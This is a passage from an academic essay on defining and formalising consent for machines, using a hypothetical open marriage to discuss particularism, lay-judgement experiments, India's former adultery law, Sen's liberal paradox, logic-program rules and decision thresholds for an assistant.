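Moral particularists have a general explanation for why these tests fail. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that supports an act in one case may count against it in another. A week to think usually makes consent more reliable, but if Ana spends the week reminding Ben what rent costs, the extra time makes his consent less free. The builder can add an exception for pressure during the week, but a particularist will expect that exception to fail in some cases too.

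A particularist can accept the objection that coercion always counts against the validity of consent, because "coercion" is already a moral term. The difficulty is then to state, without moral terms, when an ultimatum amounts to coercion.

The open texture of terms such as "consent" creates a separate problem when a case arises that nobody foresaw. Suppose Ben uses an AI assistant that answers routine messages in his style. Ana texts him to ask about Carl, and the assistant replies "fine by me". Ben reads the exchange that evening and does nothing. Someone who defined consent as "a communication from the giver" before such assistants existed would not have decided whether this counts.

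If particularism is right, no finite list of general conditions gives the correct verdict in every case, so a logic program based on such a list will sometimes be wrong. Other kinds of machine might still be able to judge consent. A trained neural network, for example, is finite but can return a verdict on any description without consulting a list of conditions. Human brains are finite too, so if finiteness alone ruled out good judgement, people could not judge consent either. A particularist might reply that people acquire moral sensitivity by growing up among other people, but that is a claim about what machines lack and needs a separate argument.

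Particularism weakens any guarantee that a machine is correct. If a new feature can reverse the effect of familiar ones, success on a thousand test cases does not show that the machine will be right about the next. This applies to learned models as well as written rules. Open texture is mainly a problem for programs that always return a verdict. With negation as failure, a program that stored the assistant's reply as Ben's consent would release Ana, because nothing on file invalidates that consent. A better program could report that its definition does not settle the case.

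### What lay people count as consent

Deception looks easier to encode than coercion, since one can often check whether a statement was false, but philosophers dispute which lies invalidate consent. According to *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018), the philosopher Tom Dougherty holds that deception invalidates consent to sex whenever it concerns a deal-breaker, a fact that would have led the person to refuse. He rejects the more lenient view that lying to a sexual partner about things like one's occupation or romantic intentions is only a minor wrong. At the other extreme, *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* outlines a view on which neither false beliefs nor ignorance makes a decision less autonomous. Philosophers therefore disagree about Singh's criterion of truth.

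Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent*, tested what lay people in the United States think. In a typical story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men. Frank is married but tells her that he is not, and she agrees to sleep with him. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far she had consented. The table gives average ratings from several of the experiments:

| How the person came to agree | Average consent rating |
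|---|---|
| Police lied about what they were searching for | 82 |
| Frank lied about being married | 77 |
| A seller lied about termites in a house | 73 |
| A surgeon lied about insurance cover | 67 |
| A man lied about having HIV and passed it on | 49 |
| A man threatened to reveal a woman's secret | 31 |
| A man pretended to be his twin brother, the woman's boyfriend | 26 |

The 100 people who read about Frank rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 out of 100, but only 12% rated Ellen's consent below the midpoint. A nationally representative sample gave similar answers about sex, surgery, police searches, research and contracts.

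To test whether participants meant only that Ellen had said yes, Sommers gave 111 people a story about either a lie or a threat. In a pilot study, people had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong. The woman agreed in both stories, but the average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Participants often commented that the deceived woman could have refused, whereas the threatened woman had no real choice.

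Another experiment compared deception with a refusal. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon offers to remove a bunion on her other foot at the same time. She will agree only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon truthfully tells her that it does not, she refuses, and he removes the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 when she refused and 42 when she was deceived. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating after the lie than after the refusal. Her agreement therefore mattered morally to them even though she had been deceived, but they did not treat it as full consent, since 42 is below the midpoint of the scale.

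Sommers found in an experiment with 604 participants that essential lies undermine consent more than material ones. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants to help students learn. The professor tells him either an essential lie, about which part of the body he will examine, or a material lie, about whether the students will learn anything new. Participants thought the students' learning mattered more to Brett.

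Later work examined the consent giver's state of mind. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, compared people who think a decision through, people who could do so but don't, and people who lack the ability. Participants rated the validity of their consent on a scale from 1 to 7:

| The consent giver | Surgery, sex or a police search (364 participants) | Surgery only (384 participants) |
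|---|---|---|
| Thinks it through | 5.98 | 6.15 |
| Could think it through but doesn't | 6.38 | 5.93 |
| Cannot think it through | 4.78 | 5.21 |

In the second study, some people consented without thinking it through, acting on impulse, superstition, peer pressure or too little information, and made the wrong choice for themselves. Their consent was still not rated significantly lower than that of people who decided carefully. Lay people therefore seem to care whether someone is able to decide well, but not whether they do. Even the consent of people who lacked this ability scored above the scale's midpoint of 4. The researchers excluded more than a third of the second study's recruits for failing attention checks, so the results may reflect unusually careful readers.

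Under this lay standard, Ben's consent would be valid if he gave in because his friends called him old-fashioned. But Demaree-Cotton and Sommers deliberately left out external constraints, so their results do not show what people would think of Ana's ultimatum. The experiment in which Kevin threatens to reveal a secret is closer to Ana's case, but Kevin has much less right to reveal it than Ana has to leave.

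### Choosing between the two concepts

A builder can encode either concept of deception in one line. F is the fact that X lied about:

```
invalid(S,X,Y) :- consented(S,X,Y), lied(X,S,F),
                  essential(F).
invalid(S,X,Y) :- consented(S,X,Y), lied(X,S,F),
                  dealbreaker(S,F).
```

The first rule approximates the lay concept, and the second approximates Dougherty's. Suppose Ben would never agree to Ana sleeping with one of his colleagues, but he agrees to her sleeping with Carl after she lies about Carl being a colleague. The second rule invalidates Ben's consent. The first probably does not, because Ben knew he was agreeing to sex between Ana and Carl.

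The two rules need different information. `essential` requires a single list for everybody, but nobody has found a principled way to separate the act itself from its surrounding details. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for a measure that does not depend on people's views about consent, since otherwise the explanation would be circular. Of the two linguistic tests she considered for how people think about actions, the "by" test predicted their judgements about consent and the "basically doing" test did not. The "by" test might help a builder predict lay judgements, but it does not show that those judgements are right. `dealbreaker` requires information specific to Ben, including what he would have said if he had known the truth.

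Sommers points out that the lay concept also has a moral drawback. It applies the same standard to everyone, although the purpose of consent is to let people decide what matters to them. If Ben cares more about his colleagues than about anything else in the arrangement, a rule that ignores this does little to protect his control over his marriage.

The choice should depend on the machine's task. A system that predicts jury verdicts should use the lay concept. A system that judges whether Ana wronged Ben has good reason to use deal-breakers, and should say so. A system that advises Ana can treat Ben's consent as invalid if either rule makes it invalid, because she can still tell him the truth and ask again. Singh notes that writing on consent usually examines possible violations after the fact, whereas an agent also has to decide whether it may act on someone's consent.

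The lay concept may also discourage victims from complaining. Sommers suggests that deceived people may wrongly believe they have given up their rights. In four studies, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*) found that clauses consumers had not read when signing still affected them after they discovered the fraud. If Ben signed a written agreement about Carl, he might feel bound by it even after learning that Ana had lied. A machine that told him his consent was valid would reinforce that feeling.

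### Wrongs that survive free consent

People expand the list of conditions that invalidate consent partly because they assume that every sexual wrong involves a lack of consent. Rees and Ichikawa (2024) reject this assumption in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*. They describe Lily, who is 15 and enthusiastically begins a sexual relationship with Kyle, who is 22, and Taylor, a 20-year-old student whose professor encourages her infatuation until they have an affair. Rees and Ichikawa argue that Lily and Taylor can consent freely, but that Kyle and the professor still seriously wrong them.

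They argue that almost everyone regards sex without consent as rape, yet even people who want universities to ban such affairs rarely call for the professor to be prosecuted for sexual assault. They also point out that under Canadian criminal law, the consent of a person under 16 is no defence, but the law does not state that the person cannot consent.

Their main argument concerns what they call "agential demotion". Their account lets Taylor recognise that she was wronged and still see herself as capable of making her own decisions. If she could only have been wronged because she could not consent, she would have to choose between the two.

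On this view, Ben could have validly released Ana from her promise even though she used the ultimatum to exploit his dependence on her. The machine should then report separately whether Ana broke her duty of fidelity and whether she exploited Ben. This avoids treating Ben as incapable of making decisions about his marriage, but the builder has to define exploitation, which is no easier than defining coercion. Rees and Ichikawa also accept that sufficient duress invalidates consent, so their argument does not settle whether Ana's ultimatum was severe enough to do so.

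They also argue that people are usually the best authorities on whether they have consented, and when they say that someone has mistreated them, but not when they say that no one has. If Ben says "I agreed, and she did nothing wrong", the machine should therefore give the first claim more weight than the second.

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, objects to focusing on permission on different grounds. He criticises the "Gate Opener Model", on which the main purpose of consent is to give people control over what others may do to them. In his example, Mary's husband Ted does not recognise that he needs her consent to sex, but she can stop him at any time by creating a protective barrier. Healey also supposes that she controls whether he would wrong her by touching her. Mary has all the control that consent is meant to provide on this model, yet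 something is badly wrong with the marriage.

What is missing, according to Healey, is a shared understanding with three parts:

- Each person treats the other's consent as a limit on what to do.
- Each believes that they both do this.
- Each believes that the other believes it too.

Suppose Ana and Ben are married, their software assistants negotiate an agreement about Carl, and Ana's assistant will not book a hotel room without Ben's approval. Ana may keep to the agreement only because the software stops her from breaking it. The consent formats described earlier cannot distinguish this from a marriage in which she cares what Ben agreed to.

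Ben's consent could still be valid. Healey discusses part of what makes consent valuable, and warns that conditions for valid consent do not follow directly from it. His claims are also mainly about close personal relationships. But they give a builder a reason to make the assistant encourage Ana and Ben to talk to each other, even if it could get Ben's approval without a conversation.

### Working without a complete definition

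Courts decide cases about consent without a complete definition. The first jury in Bill Cosby's sexual assault case could not agree. The second asked the judge for the legal definition of consent, and according to Sommers, he told the jurors to decide what it meant to them. This shows that an institution can work with an undefined term, but it relies on human judgement to do so.

Courts also rely on procedures. In England, a bank that accepts a wife's guarantee of her husband's debts must normally ensure that a solicitor has explained the risks to her. A machine could require that Ben talk to an adviser Ana did not choose, and that his agreement take effect only after two weeks. These steps are easy to specify and protect against haste and ignorance. They protect less against dependence, since an adviser can explain Ben's situation to him without improving it.

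Precedents let a court extend a definition gradually. Researchers in AI and law have formalised one way of doing this, known as a fortiori reasoning. Let P be the set of factors that favour valid consent and D the set that count against it. A precedent that found consent valid also governs a new case if:

P(new) ⊇ P(old) and D(new) ⊆ D(old)

A precedent covers a new case if the new case has every factor that favoured validity in the old one and no new factor against it. Suppose a panel has accepted the consent of a husband who faced an ultimatum but had a week to think and enough savings to leave. The precedent also covers a husband in the same position who took independent advice, but it does not cover Ben, because he has no savings.

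A particularist will object that this method relies on each factor always affecting consent in the same direction. If a week to think can sometimes make consent worse, adding that week to a case could change the verdict. The method therefore works best for factors whose effect people agree on, such as independent advice.

A builder can also give up on covering every case. The machine needs some conditions that are sufficient for valid consent and others that are sufficient to invalidate it, and passes everything else to a person:

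| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid | Ben has a good income, suggests the open marriage himself and knows all the relevant facts |
| Invalid | Ben agrees because Ana threatens to hurt him |
| Ask a person | Ben agrees because Ana would otherwise leave and he has no income |

The two sets of sufficient conditions must be correct but need not be complete. This is the best reply to the argument from open texture, because an unforeseen case should fall into the last row. It is a weaker reply to particularism, since a particularist may doubt that even the conditions for valid consent hold without exception. The approach also requires someone suitable to decide the cases in the last row. If Ana is using an app alone at midnight, the only person available may be Ana, who has an interest in the answer.

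Human judges are also an imperfect standard. The story about HIV split participants roughly in half. *Study finds alcohol and relationship context skew perceptions of sexual consent* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that students' judgements about consent varied with alcohol, the type of relationship and the evaluator's gender. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) made an intrusive request of 209 participants. Almost all subjects handed over their phones for a search, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people who decide whether a suspect freely consented to a police search are likely to underestimate how much pressure the suspect felt. A person who reviews Ben's case could likewise underestimate how hard it was for him to refuse.

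A machine therefore should not have to be infallible before anyone uses it. But some answers are better than others even when people disagree, and a machine's mistakes can spread further than a person's. A popular assistant with a poor definition of coercion would make the same mistake about every spouse in Ben's position, whereas mistakes may vary from one jury to another.

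## Whose consent is required

A machine may apply a good definition of valid consent and still ask the wrong person. India's criminal law contained this mistake for more than 150 years. Under Section 497, a man committed adultery if he had sex with a woman he knew, or had reason to believe, was another man's wife, "without the consent or connivance of that man" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 497 in The Indian Penal Code, 1860*). He faced up to five years in prison, a fine or both. Rape was a separate offence, and the wife was exempt from punishment.

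As a logic program, the rule might look like this, with `knew` covering both knowledge and reason to believe:

```
offence(M) :- man(M), sex(M,W), married(W,H), H != M,
              knew(M,W), not rape(M,W),
              not consented(H,M,W), not connived(H,M,W).
```

This has the same form as the rule with an exception for the spouse's consent, and a solver would run it without error. The fault shows only when one changes who does what. Suppose that Carl has a wife, Dina:

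| Event | Who commits the offence | Whose consent prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sleeps with Carl | Carl | Ben's |
| Ben sleeps with Dina | Ben | Carl's |
| Ben sleeps with an unmarried woman | Nobody | No consent is needed |

Ben is unfaithful to Ana in the last two rows, but her consent makes no difference in either.

In 2018, on a petition by Joseph Shine, five judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously struck down the section. In *Joseph Shine versus Union of India*, Nariman (2018), one of the five, called it archaic. He rejected the defence that it protected the sanctity of marriage, because a husband could destroy his marriage by sleeping with an unmarried woman and commit no offence. There was also no offence if a husband consented to another man sleeping with his wife, so Nariman concluded that the section really protected the husband's proprietary right in her. According to the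 government's summary in a later order (Supreme Court of India, 2023), the ruling rested on Articles 14, 15 and 21 of the Constitution, which protect equality, freedom from discrimination and personal liberty.

The form of the rule supports Nariman's conclusion. Section 497 imposed a duty on Carl, who had promised Ben nothing, but none on Ana, as if Ben owned her.

A builder can test for this kind of bias by swapping the husband and wife and checking that the verdict stays the same. But a rule that treated each spouse as the other's property, or one that required the consent of both spouses' mothers, would also pass that test.

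### Everyone affected, or everyone with a claim

Two general rules could tell a machine whom to ask:

- The affected-party rule: an act is permissible only if everyone whose interests it touches has consented.
- The claim-holder rule: an act breaches nobody's claim if everyone who holds a claim against it has waived that claim.

In symbols, where claim(x, y, a) means that x has a claim against y that y not do a:

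- permissible(a) → ∀x (affected(x, a) → consents(x, a))
- no breach(a) ↔ ∀x∀y (claim(x, y, a) → waived(x, y, a))

The affected-party rule has some appeal. Singh, for example, holds that those adversely affected by an action should ideally consent to it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent governs when a software agent's actions affect bystanders who never dealt with it. The table below shows how the two rules treat four people or groups if Ana sleeps with Carl. The last column assumes that fidelity is a promise between spouses.

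| Person | Affected-party rule | Claim-holder rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Must consent | Must release Ana |
| Dina | Must consent | Must release Carl |
| Ana and Ben's small children | Must consent, but are too young to | Have claims to care, but none to their parents' fidelity |
| A neighbour who disapproves | Must consent, if distress counts as an effect | Has no claim |

Under the affected-party rule, anyone whom the act upsets has a veto. The children are a further problem because they can't give valid consent, and Ana and Ben normally decide for them. If parents may consent for their children, requiring the children's consent protects nobody. If they may not, no parent could have an open marriage.

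The rule also forbids things that almost everyone permits. Ana could not leave Ben without his consent, since a separation would affect him badly. Another man who had hoped to marry her could have stopped her wedding. Requiring consent only from people who would be seriously harmed would exclude most neighbours, but Ben could still stop Ana from leaving.

Accepting less than unanimity also weakens the veto. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) sets out a principle of stake-weighted unanimity with a threshold θ. At θ = 1, everyone must agree, while a lower value represents an institution's decision to relax the principle. The paper does not apply this to adultery, but suppose a builder does, requiring the people who consent to hold at least a share θ of the total stakes. The builder gives Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina 20 points each, the two children 8 each and the neighbour 4, for a total of 100.

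If Ben refuses and everyone else agrees, with a guardian answering for the children, the share is 80%. If Ben agrees but the neighbour refuses and nobody can answer for the children, the share is also 80%. Any threshold that lets Ana go ahead in the second case lets her overrule Ben in the first. The builder could give Ben more points, but would first have to decide on other grounds that his objection is special.

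The claim-holder rule starts from that decision. Harm to the children still counts against the affair, but a machine can weigh that harm without asking for their consent. It can also give the neighbour's annoyance very little weight.

There is also a practical objection to asking everyone. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* predicts that requests for consent to every decision will fail, because cookie banners have taught people to click without thinking. A neighbour who received a request about every marriage in the street would probably click without thinking too.

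### Preferences about other people's private lives

A builder might give up on vetoes and have the machine combine everybody's preferences instead. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that this can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom. He starts from the idea that if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them even if the majority would like them white.

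In Sen's framework, a social state is a complete description of society, and each person ranks the possible states. A social decision function turns these rankings into a social preference, under which every finite set of states must contain at least one best state. Sen asks the function to meet three conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the function works for every possible combination of rankings.
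- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, society prefers x to y.
- Minimal liberalism: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. Whichever state of the pair that person prefers, society prefers too.

No social decision function meets all three. Sen's example concerns two people, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible states:

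- a: Prude reads the book.
- b: Lewd reads the book.
- c: Nobody reads it.

Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it, so he ranks the states c, a, b. Lewd would most enjoy making Prude read it, and would rather read it himself than waste it, so he ranks them a, b, c. The conflict then follows in four steps:

1. The states a and c differ only in whether Prude reads the book, so he decides between them. Society prefers c to a.
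2. The states b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads it, so he decides between them. Society prefers b to c.
3. Both prefer a to b, so by the Pareto principle society prefers a to b.
4. Society therefore prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and no state is best.

The cycle arises because each man cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. Ana and her neighbour could be in the same position if each cared more about the other's marriage than about her own. The affected-party rule would avoid the cycle by protecting the status quo. Prude objects to both alternatives, so nobody would read the book, and Lewd would lose his freedom to read it.

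One response is to ignore nosy preferences. Geist (2009), in a presentation also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, replies that rankings are only indirect evidence of people's reasons. Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book, and a neighbour who objects to Ana's affair may be concerned about her children. A machine that received only rankings could not distinguish these concerns from nosiness.

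The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people may waive their rights. If both men insist on their rights, the result is b, Prude's worst outcome. If Prude waives his right not to read the book, the result is a, which he prefers to b. This fits the claim-holder rule well, because Prude controls whether to waive his right. But a machine must not conclude that he has waived it merely because he would gain by doing so, just as it must not treat a prediction that Ana would agree to sex as her consent.

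Later work suggests that the conflict is hard to define away. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of it for the republican idea of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, and argues that restricting which preferences people may have does not easily resolve that version either. Mapping Ignorance describes a generalisation by the philosopher Hun Chung that covers people who conceptualise the same events differently. Such differences are common with adultery, since Ana's neighbour may describe as a sin what Ana describes as an evening with Carl.

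The result also matters for models that learn from people's judgements. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) argues that training on human feedback can run into the same conflict, using a version of Sen's example in which two people rate three outputs of a language model. People who rate stories about open marriages are mostly judging other people's marriages, so a developer who pools their ratings is collecting the kind of preference that causes the conflict.

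The claim-holder rule avoids Sen's problem because it does not rank societies and does not use the neighbour's preferences. But the rule does not specify which claims people have, so somebody has to decide that. Minimal liberalism has a similar gap, since it requires only that each of two people be decisive over some pair of states, without specifying which pair.

### Where the list of claims comes from

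Different theories of claims give different answers about the same night. The table lists whose permission Ana and Carl need, and to whom each person gives it:

| Theory | Permissions needed |
|---|---|
| People have claims only over their own bodies | Ana to Carl, Carl to Ana |
| Spouses also have claims from promises | The same two, plus Ben to Ana and Dina to Carl |
| Outsiders must also respect a marriage | The same four, plus Ben to Carl and Dina to Ana |
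| Section 497 | Ana to Carl (otherwise he may be guilty of rape), and Ben to Carl |

A model of consent cannot show which of these theories is right, because people can waive only claims they already have. In the model of Apeiron and colleagues, the builder lists the norms and each agent's resources before anyone consents. If the builder leaves Dina out, the program does not check for her consent and reports no error. It would also process section 497's list in the same way as any other.

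The list of people whose consent is required has to come from an argument about marriage. Wasserstrom and McKeever trace the wrong of infidelity to broken promises or commitments, which supports the second row for couples who have promised to be faithful. Someone who thinks that Carl also wrongs Ben has to explain how Ana's promise could bind Carl. If Carl's only wrong is helping Ana break her promise, Ben only has to release her from it for Carl to do no wrong.

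### Two married couples

Suppose the second row is right, and that both couples have promised to be faithful. Before Ana and Carl have sex, four people have to do something, but not the same thing:

- Ana consents to what Carl does to her body.
- Carl consents to what Ana does to his.
- Ben releases Ana from her promise.
- Dina releases Carl from his.

The affected-party rule would also require everybody to agree to everything, and would extend that requirement to the children, the neighbour and anyone else who minds. Section 497 would not require Dina's consent.

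This short program for the two promises is an illustration. The builder enters the sex in both directions, as `sex(ana,carl)` and `sex(carl,ana)`:

```
wrongs(X,S) :- sex(X,Y), promised(X,S), S != Y,
               not waived(S,X,Y).
```

If Ben and Dina have both given their releases, the program derives no wrong. If Dina withdraws hers before the act, it derives only `wrongs(carl,dina)`. Ana still does not break her promise to Ben, but she may do wrong by helping Carl break his promise to Dina. If so, the builder needs a separate rule about helping.

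A single variable called `consent`, which the builder sets to true or false for the whole group, would lose this information. It can also give the wrong verdict. Suppose each new message sets the variable to what its sender wants:

| Event | Ben's release of Ana | Dina's release of Carl | Shared variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: both agree | Yes | Yes | True |
| Thursday: Dina withdraws | Yes | No | False |
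| Friday: Ben withdraws | No | No | False |
| Saturday morning: Dina agrees again | No | Yes | True |

On Saturday evening, the shared variable leads the program to clear Ana and Carl even though Ben objects. A more careful programmer would make the variable true only when everyone agrees, but the program would still need a separate record of each person's consent to calculate it.

Addressed waivers also prevent consent to one affair from counting as consent to another. Suppose Ben agrees to Ana having an affair with Carl, while Dina agrees to Carl having one with a different woman. A program that only counted agreements would count two and miss the wrong to Dina. With addressed waivers, the program still derives `wrongs(carl,dina)` because `waived(dina,carl,ana)` is missing.

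Couples may make their releases depend on one another. Suppose that Ben would also like to sleep with Dina. He will release Ana if she releases him, and she will release him if he releases her. A direct translation is:

```
waived(ben,ana,carl) :- waived(ana,ben,dina).
waived(ana,ben,dina) :- waived(ben,ana,carl).
```

The solver derives neither waiver, because each depends on the other and answer set programming does not allow conclusions supported only by each other. Yet most people would say that Ben and Ana have reached an agreement. The builder can fix this by storing each person's offer as a fact and deriving both waivers once both offers are stored. If either spouse withdraws their offer, both waivers lapse. For the two couples to swap partners, Dina and Carl would also have to release each other, and each new pair would still need to agree to the sex at the time.

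### Published models with several givers

Apeiron and colleagues allow one giver and one receiver in each consent instance and assume, for simplicity, that each resource has one owner. A builder could create one instance for every release, but the published algorithms would not connect them. The algorithm that determines whether to act requests consent from one owner and returns "True" if that owner agrees. For Ana, it would have to check everyone with a claim and return "True" only if all the consents were active.

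The builder also has to check the order of the names, because the definition of a consent instance puts the giver before the receiver, while the algorithms that request and monitor consent put the receiver first. A program that mixed the two orders could record that Ana had released Ben when in fact Ben had released Ana.

Apeiron asks what consent among several parties would consist of and how its life cycle would change. Its example is a group photo that an AI agent may post online, although the people in it agree to different extents. Much of the related research is about shared photos. The computer scientists Jose Such and Natalia Criado noted that people often negotiate over shared items and make concessions, but the privacy controls on social media applied only one party's preferences.

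*Mitigating Privacy Conflicts* (Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that handle these conflicts by modelling what other people believe and want. The agents can either make allowances for those people or insist on their own user's privacy. In simulations, this improved privacy for all parties, and more so when the agents kept updating what they knew about one another. *Privacy for Everyone* (Aydın, Demir and Yolum) uses learning agents to handle shared content whose subjects have different expectations. *Privacy in Collaborative Systems*, a Utrecht thesis, proposes an auction in which everyone concerned bids for a privacy setting. The auction is meant to give each person similar influence over time.

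These methods suit a photo, because the group needs one decision and people can take turns getting their way. They don't suit promises of fidelity, because Ben doesn't release Ana from her promise by losing an auction to her.

*JustAct* (2025), a framework for organisations that share data, is closer to what the two couples need. In its medical example, a written rule blocks a task that relies on patients' consent if trusted consent is missing. A hospital also publishes the conditions under which it authorises a task, so others can use that authorisation without contacting it each time. Ben could similarly publish a conditional release, but he would also need a way to notify everyone if he withdrew it.

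When several people agree to a plan with many steps, it also matters what each of them agrees to. *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) gives every agent a veto at each step and compares two ways of using it. Under memoryless consent, an agent accepts a step if she can interpret that step by itself. Under audited consent, she must be able to interpret the total change so far. Each check can block plans that the other allows. Small steps that she understands may add up to a position that she does not, and only the audit stops them. In one of the paper's examples, a step in a direction that scores 0 for interpretability fails the memoryless check but passes the audit, because the combined position (1, 0.3) lies mostly in a direction she understands and scores about 0.917. The paper also shows that choosing between the two checks at each step can permit plans that neither would permit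 if used throughout.

Ben could run into the first problem if he agreed to a dinner, then a night, then a weekend, and then found that Ana was living with Carl half the time. A machine that asked him only about the next step would have his agreement to every step, but not to the arrangement as a whole. It should therefore also ask both Ben and Dina about the whole arrangement from time to time.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes collective consent for cases where asking each person is not feasible. Assemblies of citizens would give this consent after deliberating. One of the paper's imagined cases is consent to training generative AI models. No assembly could release Ana from her promise to Ben, and asking him is feasible. But an assembly might reasonably recommend what a machine should assume about couples who never discussed fidelity, since that is a question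 about claims that no single couple's consent can answer.

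## How a machine could find out whether consent was given

Suppose a builder has settled that Ana promised Ben fidelity and that only he can release her, and has defined what makes a release valid. The machine can then state the rule correctly but still cannot determine whether Ana would break it tonight. That depends on whether Ben released her in a private conversation, and the machine's information about that usually comes from Ana, who wants the answer to be yes.

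Bolinger points out that consent also changes what third parties have reason to do. If someone takes a mug without permission, other people have some reason to help the owner get it back, but not if the owner agreed. Consent can change their reasons in this way only if they can observe it, and a scheduling assistant that Ana asks to book a hotel room can observe very little.

### How sure the machine has to be

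All the numbers in this example are invented. Ana asks the assistant to book a room for her and Carl. If the assistant wrongly assumes that Ben consented, it helps her break her promise, which costs 9. If it wrongly assumes that he did not, it refuses to help with something he agreed to, which costs 1. Let p be the probability that Ben validly consented. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the mistake multiplied by its probability:

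- Assume consent: 9 × (1 − p)
- Assume no consent: 1 × p

Assuming consent does less expected harm when 9(1 − p) < p, so p must be above 0.9. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both were equally bad, it would be 0.5, and if wrongly assuming consent were 99 times as bad, it would be 0.99.

Suppose that p is 0.3 before Ana gives any details. She then adds, "My husband knows." Of the people whose spouses consented, 90% would say this, and so would 40% of the others. Among 1,000 people in Ana's position, the numbers are:

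| | Say "my husband knows" | Don't say it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse consented | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Spouse did not consent | 280 | 420 | 700 |

Of the 550 people who say it, 270 have consent, so p rises only to about 0.49. Some of the other 280 are lying, but some are telling the truth, since a husband can know about an affair and object to it. Booking rooms for all 550 would make 280 errors with a weight of 9 each, or 2,520 in total, while refusing them all would make 270 errors with a weight of 1 each, so the assistant should refuse.

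The odds of consent start at 3 to 7 and must reach 9 to 1 to meet the threshold, so the assistant needs evidence that is at least 21 times as likely if Ben consented as if he did not. Ana's remark is only 2.25 times as likely. Four independent clues of that strength would be enough, but Ana making the same remark four times would not, because the repetitions are not independent.

A message from Ben might be enough. Suppose that 60% of people with consent could show the assistant a message in which their spouse clearly agrees, and that 2% of people without consent could show a forged one. If p starts again at 0.3, the message raises it to about 0.93. If forgery became easier and the 2% rose to 5%, p would reach only 0.84, and the assistant should refuse again.

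The starting value is also open to dispute. In the Norwegian survey described earlier, only about a tenth of those who reported sex outside their relationship had their partner's consent, leaving out people who reported it both with and without consent. If p starts at 0.1, Ana's remark raises it only to 0.2. She could fairly object that the assistant distrusts her because of what strangers did. People with permission may also be more willing to tell an assistant about their plans, in which case the survey figure would understate the probability that she has permission.

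Somebody also has to decide how bad each kind of error would be, which is a moral judgement. A logic program that uses negation as failure doesn't require this decision to be explicit, but it refuses whenever nobody has entered a consent fact, and it treats any entered fact as certain.

### Conditional answers and questions

An adviser can answer Ana without estimating p. It can tell her, "You won't break your promise to Ben if he has agreed to this, but you will if he hasn't." This is correct whatever Ben said, and Ana usually knows whether he agreed. If she is unsure because he only shrugged, the adviser can explain what would count as agreement and suggest that she ask him. She also gains nothing by lying to the adviser, since its answer doesn't depend on her account.

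A conditional answer is not enough for the scheduling assistant, because it has to decide whether to book the room. It could book only if Ana confirms that Ben agreed, which makes her responsible if the confirmation is false. But nearly everyone who wants the room will confirm, so her confirmation is almost no evidence that Ben agreed.

The assistant could instead ask Ben. Suppose that asking him carries a penalty of 0.2 and that he always answers truthfully. At p = 0.49, the expected penalty is 4.58 for booking, 0.49 for refusing and 0.2 for asking. With these penalties, asking is the best choice whenever p is between 0.2 and about 0.98.

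However, the question may reveal Ana's plans to Ben, which could put her in danger if he is violent. Once the loss from asking exceeds 0.9, asking is never the best choice, because at every value of p either booking or refusing has an expected loss of 0.9 or less.

### What a robot can take as a sign of consent

Researchers in human-robot interaction face a version of this problem when a robot has to decide whether it may touch someone or take their plate. *When Exceptions are the Norm* uses a classification from the law of intentional torts, which covers deliberate civil wrongs such as battery and trespass. The last column of the table applies that classification to Ana and Ben, whom the paper does not discuss.

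| Kind of consent | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual, express | The person is willing and puts it into words | Ben tells Ana that she may sleep with Carl |
| Actual, inferred | The person is willing, and others infer this from conduct | Ben knows what Ana plans and drives her to Carl's flat |
| Apparent | The person is not willing, but the other reasonably believes otherwise | After weeks of discussing an open marriage, Ben says "have fun with Carl" but means dinner |
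| Presumed | The person has not agreed, but the other reasonably believes that they would if asked | Ana cannot reach Ben and expects that he would agree |
| Constructive | The law allows the act even if the person objects | None |
| Reluctant | The person goes along with something unwelcome | Ben says nothing and looks away |

On the paper's state-of-mind account of actual consent, a gesture can be evidence of different things in different places. A guest at an expensive restaurant who holds out his arms when the head waiter asks "May I?" is agreeing to have his coat removed, not to be searched, though the same gesture might mean that at an airport.

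Custom can support a belief in apparent consent, as when a businessman shakes the hand of someone who, unknown to him, dislikes being touched. In marriage, custom usually supports the belief that a spouse does not consent to an affair. Ben's silence is therefore weak evidence of consent unless he and Ana have an understanding that silence means yes. The assistant is further from the facts than Ana, because it has to judge from her account whether her belief about what Ben meant is reasonable.

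Presumed consent applies mainly in emergencies, such as pushing a child out of the way of a car. Outside emergencies, it covers minor, customary contact, such as tapping a stranger on the shoulder to ask for directions. Sex with Carl is neither, so the assistant should not presume Ben's consent.

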